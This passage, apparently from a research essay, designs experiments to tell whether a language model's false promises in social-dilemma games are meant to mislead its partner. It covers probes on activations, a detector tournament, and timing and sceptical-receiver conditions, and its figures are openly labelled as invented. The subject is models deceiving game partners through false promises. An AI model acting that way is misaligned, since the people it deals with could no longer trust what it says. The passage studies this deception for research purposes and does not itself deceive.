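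A better test would compare only rounds in which the player defected. The deceptive players sent no promise in about one in ten of their defections, so researchers could compare those rounds with the defections that followed a promise, using activations from when the model was writing its message. If a probe could tell the two apart, and also worked in a different game, it would be detecting something about the false promise itself. Even then, it might be detecting only that the statement was false, rather than an intent to mislead.

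Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test a detector without labelling any individual lie. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one of them uses the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector provides useful information. In a game like Werewolf, the detector might only be identifying who has the werewolf role, so it should also have to work in other games.

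### An experiment on what the promise is for

A more direct way to learn why a model makes false promises is to change what those promises can achieve. Taylor and Bergen did this by having the opponent choose first, and false messages became much rarer. The version below adapts their idea to a social dilemma. No one has run it, and all its numbers are invented.

The sender earns 5 by defecting if the receiver cooperates and 1 if the receiver defects. The receiver is a conditional cooperator, and the sender knows this, so a false promise could be worth 4 points. Each game has one round:

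1. The sender chooses an action, and the program locks it in.
2. The sender learns whether the receiver will read its message before or after choosing.
3. The sender writes whatever it likes.
4. The receiver chooses without seeing the sender's action.
5. Both see the result, and they never meet again.

Because the sender chooses before making any promise, a change of mind cannot explain a false one. The sender learns about the timing only after choosing, so the two conditions should have about the same rate of defection.

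Suppose the sender defects in 700 of 1,000 games in each of two conditions. When the receiver reads the message before choosing, 60% of the defectors (420) promise to cooperate. When it reads the message after choosing, only 8% (56) do. The sender defects equally often in both conditions but makes far fewer false promises when they can't affect the receiver's choice. The difference of 52 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points if the games are independent. The natural conclusion is that the model made most of its promises to influence the receiver.

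It would still matter what the defectors wrote instead of false promises. If they admitted to defecting, they specifically avoided lying. If they wrote nothing about their choice, they may just have seen no point in discussing it. The cooperators' messages would help to show this. If their truthful promises became equally rare, the late timing probably discouraged all talk about actions.

Suppose instead that false promises stay near 60% in both conditions. Habit then explains them better than an intent to mislead, since the model makes them whether or not they can work. But the model may have overlooked the sentence about timing, so the experimenter should ask copies of it whether the receiver can still respond. Or it may have understood the timing and kept promising because promises didn't reduce its payoff. Deducting a small amount for each message would help to rule this out. A habit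 could also count as deceptive on the functional account if training had favoured it because it misled people.

### Adding a receiver who won't believe it

A large fall still leaves open one mundane explanation, which is that the model may make friendly promises whenever someone is about to read them and act, without considering whether the reader will be convinced. A third condition can test this by having the receiver read the message before acting, but first tell the sender, "Players often promise to cooperate and then defect, so I ignore promises." The sender hears this after its action is locked in, so the defection rate should again be 70%.

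The table gives invented results for three possible explanations. Each percentage is the share of defectors who promise to cooperate.

| Receiver | Promises aimed at being believed | Promises from habit | Promises prompted by an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the message before choosing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reads it after choosing | 8% | 58% | 8% |
| Reads it before choosing, but is sceptical | 12% | 61% | 57% |

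If false promises fall to 12% with the sceptic, the sender seems to be taking account of whether the receiver will believe its promises. However, the sceptic's remark is also a complaint about dishonesty, and the model might have responded to that. To test this, another group of senders could face a receiver who says it can't read English, which makes a promise equally useless without accusing anyone of lying.

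If 57% still promise when the receiver is sceptical, the sender may be responding out of habit to having an audience, or it may be trying to win the receiver over. The messages should help to tell these apart. A sender that wants to be believed has a reason to change its approach, perhaps by explaining why it would be foolish to defect, while one acting out of habit would probably make the same promise as before.

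Some defectors might start telling the sceptical receiver the truth, either out of honesty or in the hope of being disbelieved, a trick Sutter found. Asking copies of the sender what they expect the receiver to do would distinguish these motives.

Even the first column would not show everything Thormann requires. A model could have learned that promises work with trusting partners but not with sceptical ones, and follow that rule without representing anybody's beliefs. The best check is to vary the reason the promise can't work. The receiver might see the sender's locked choice before making its own, or the program might replace every message with a weather report. A model following a rule tied to words of distrust would start making false promises again in these versions. If false promises stayed rare in every version, and returned whenever the receiver could again be fooled, the pattern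 would be hard to explain unless the model works out what its promise will lead the receiver to believe.
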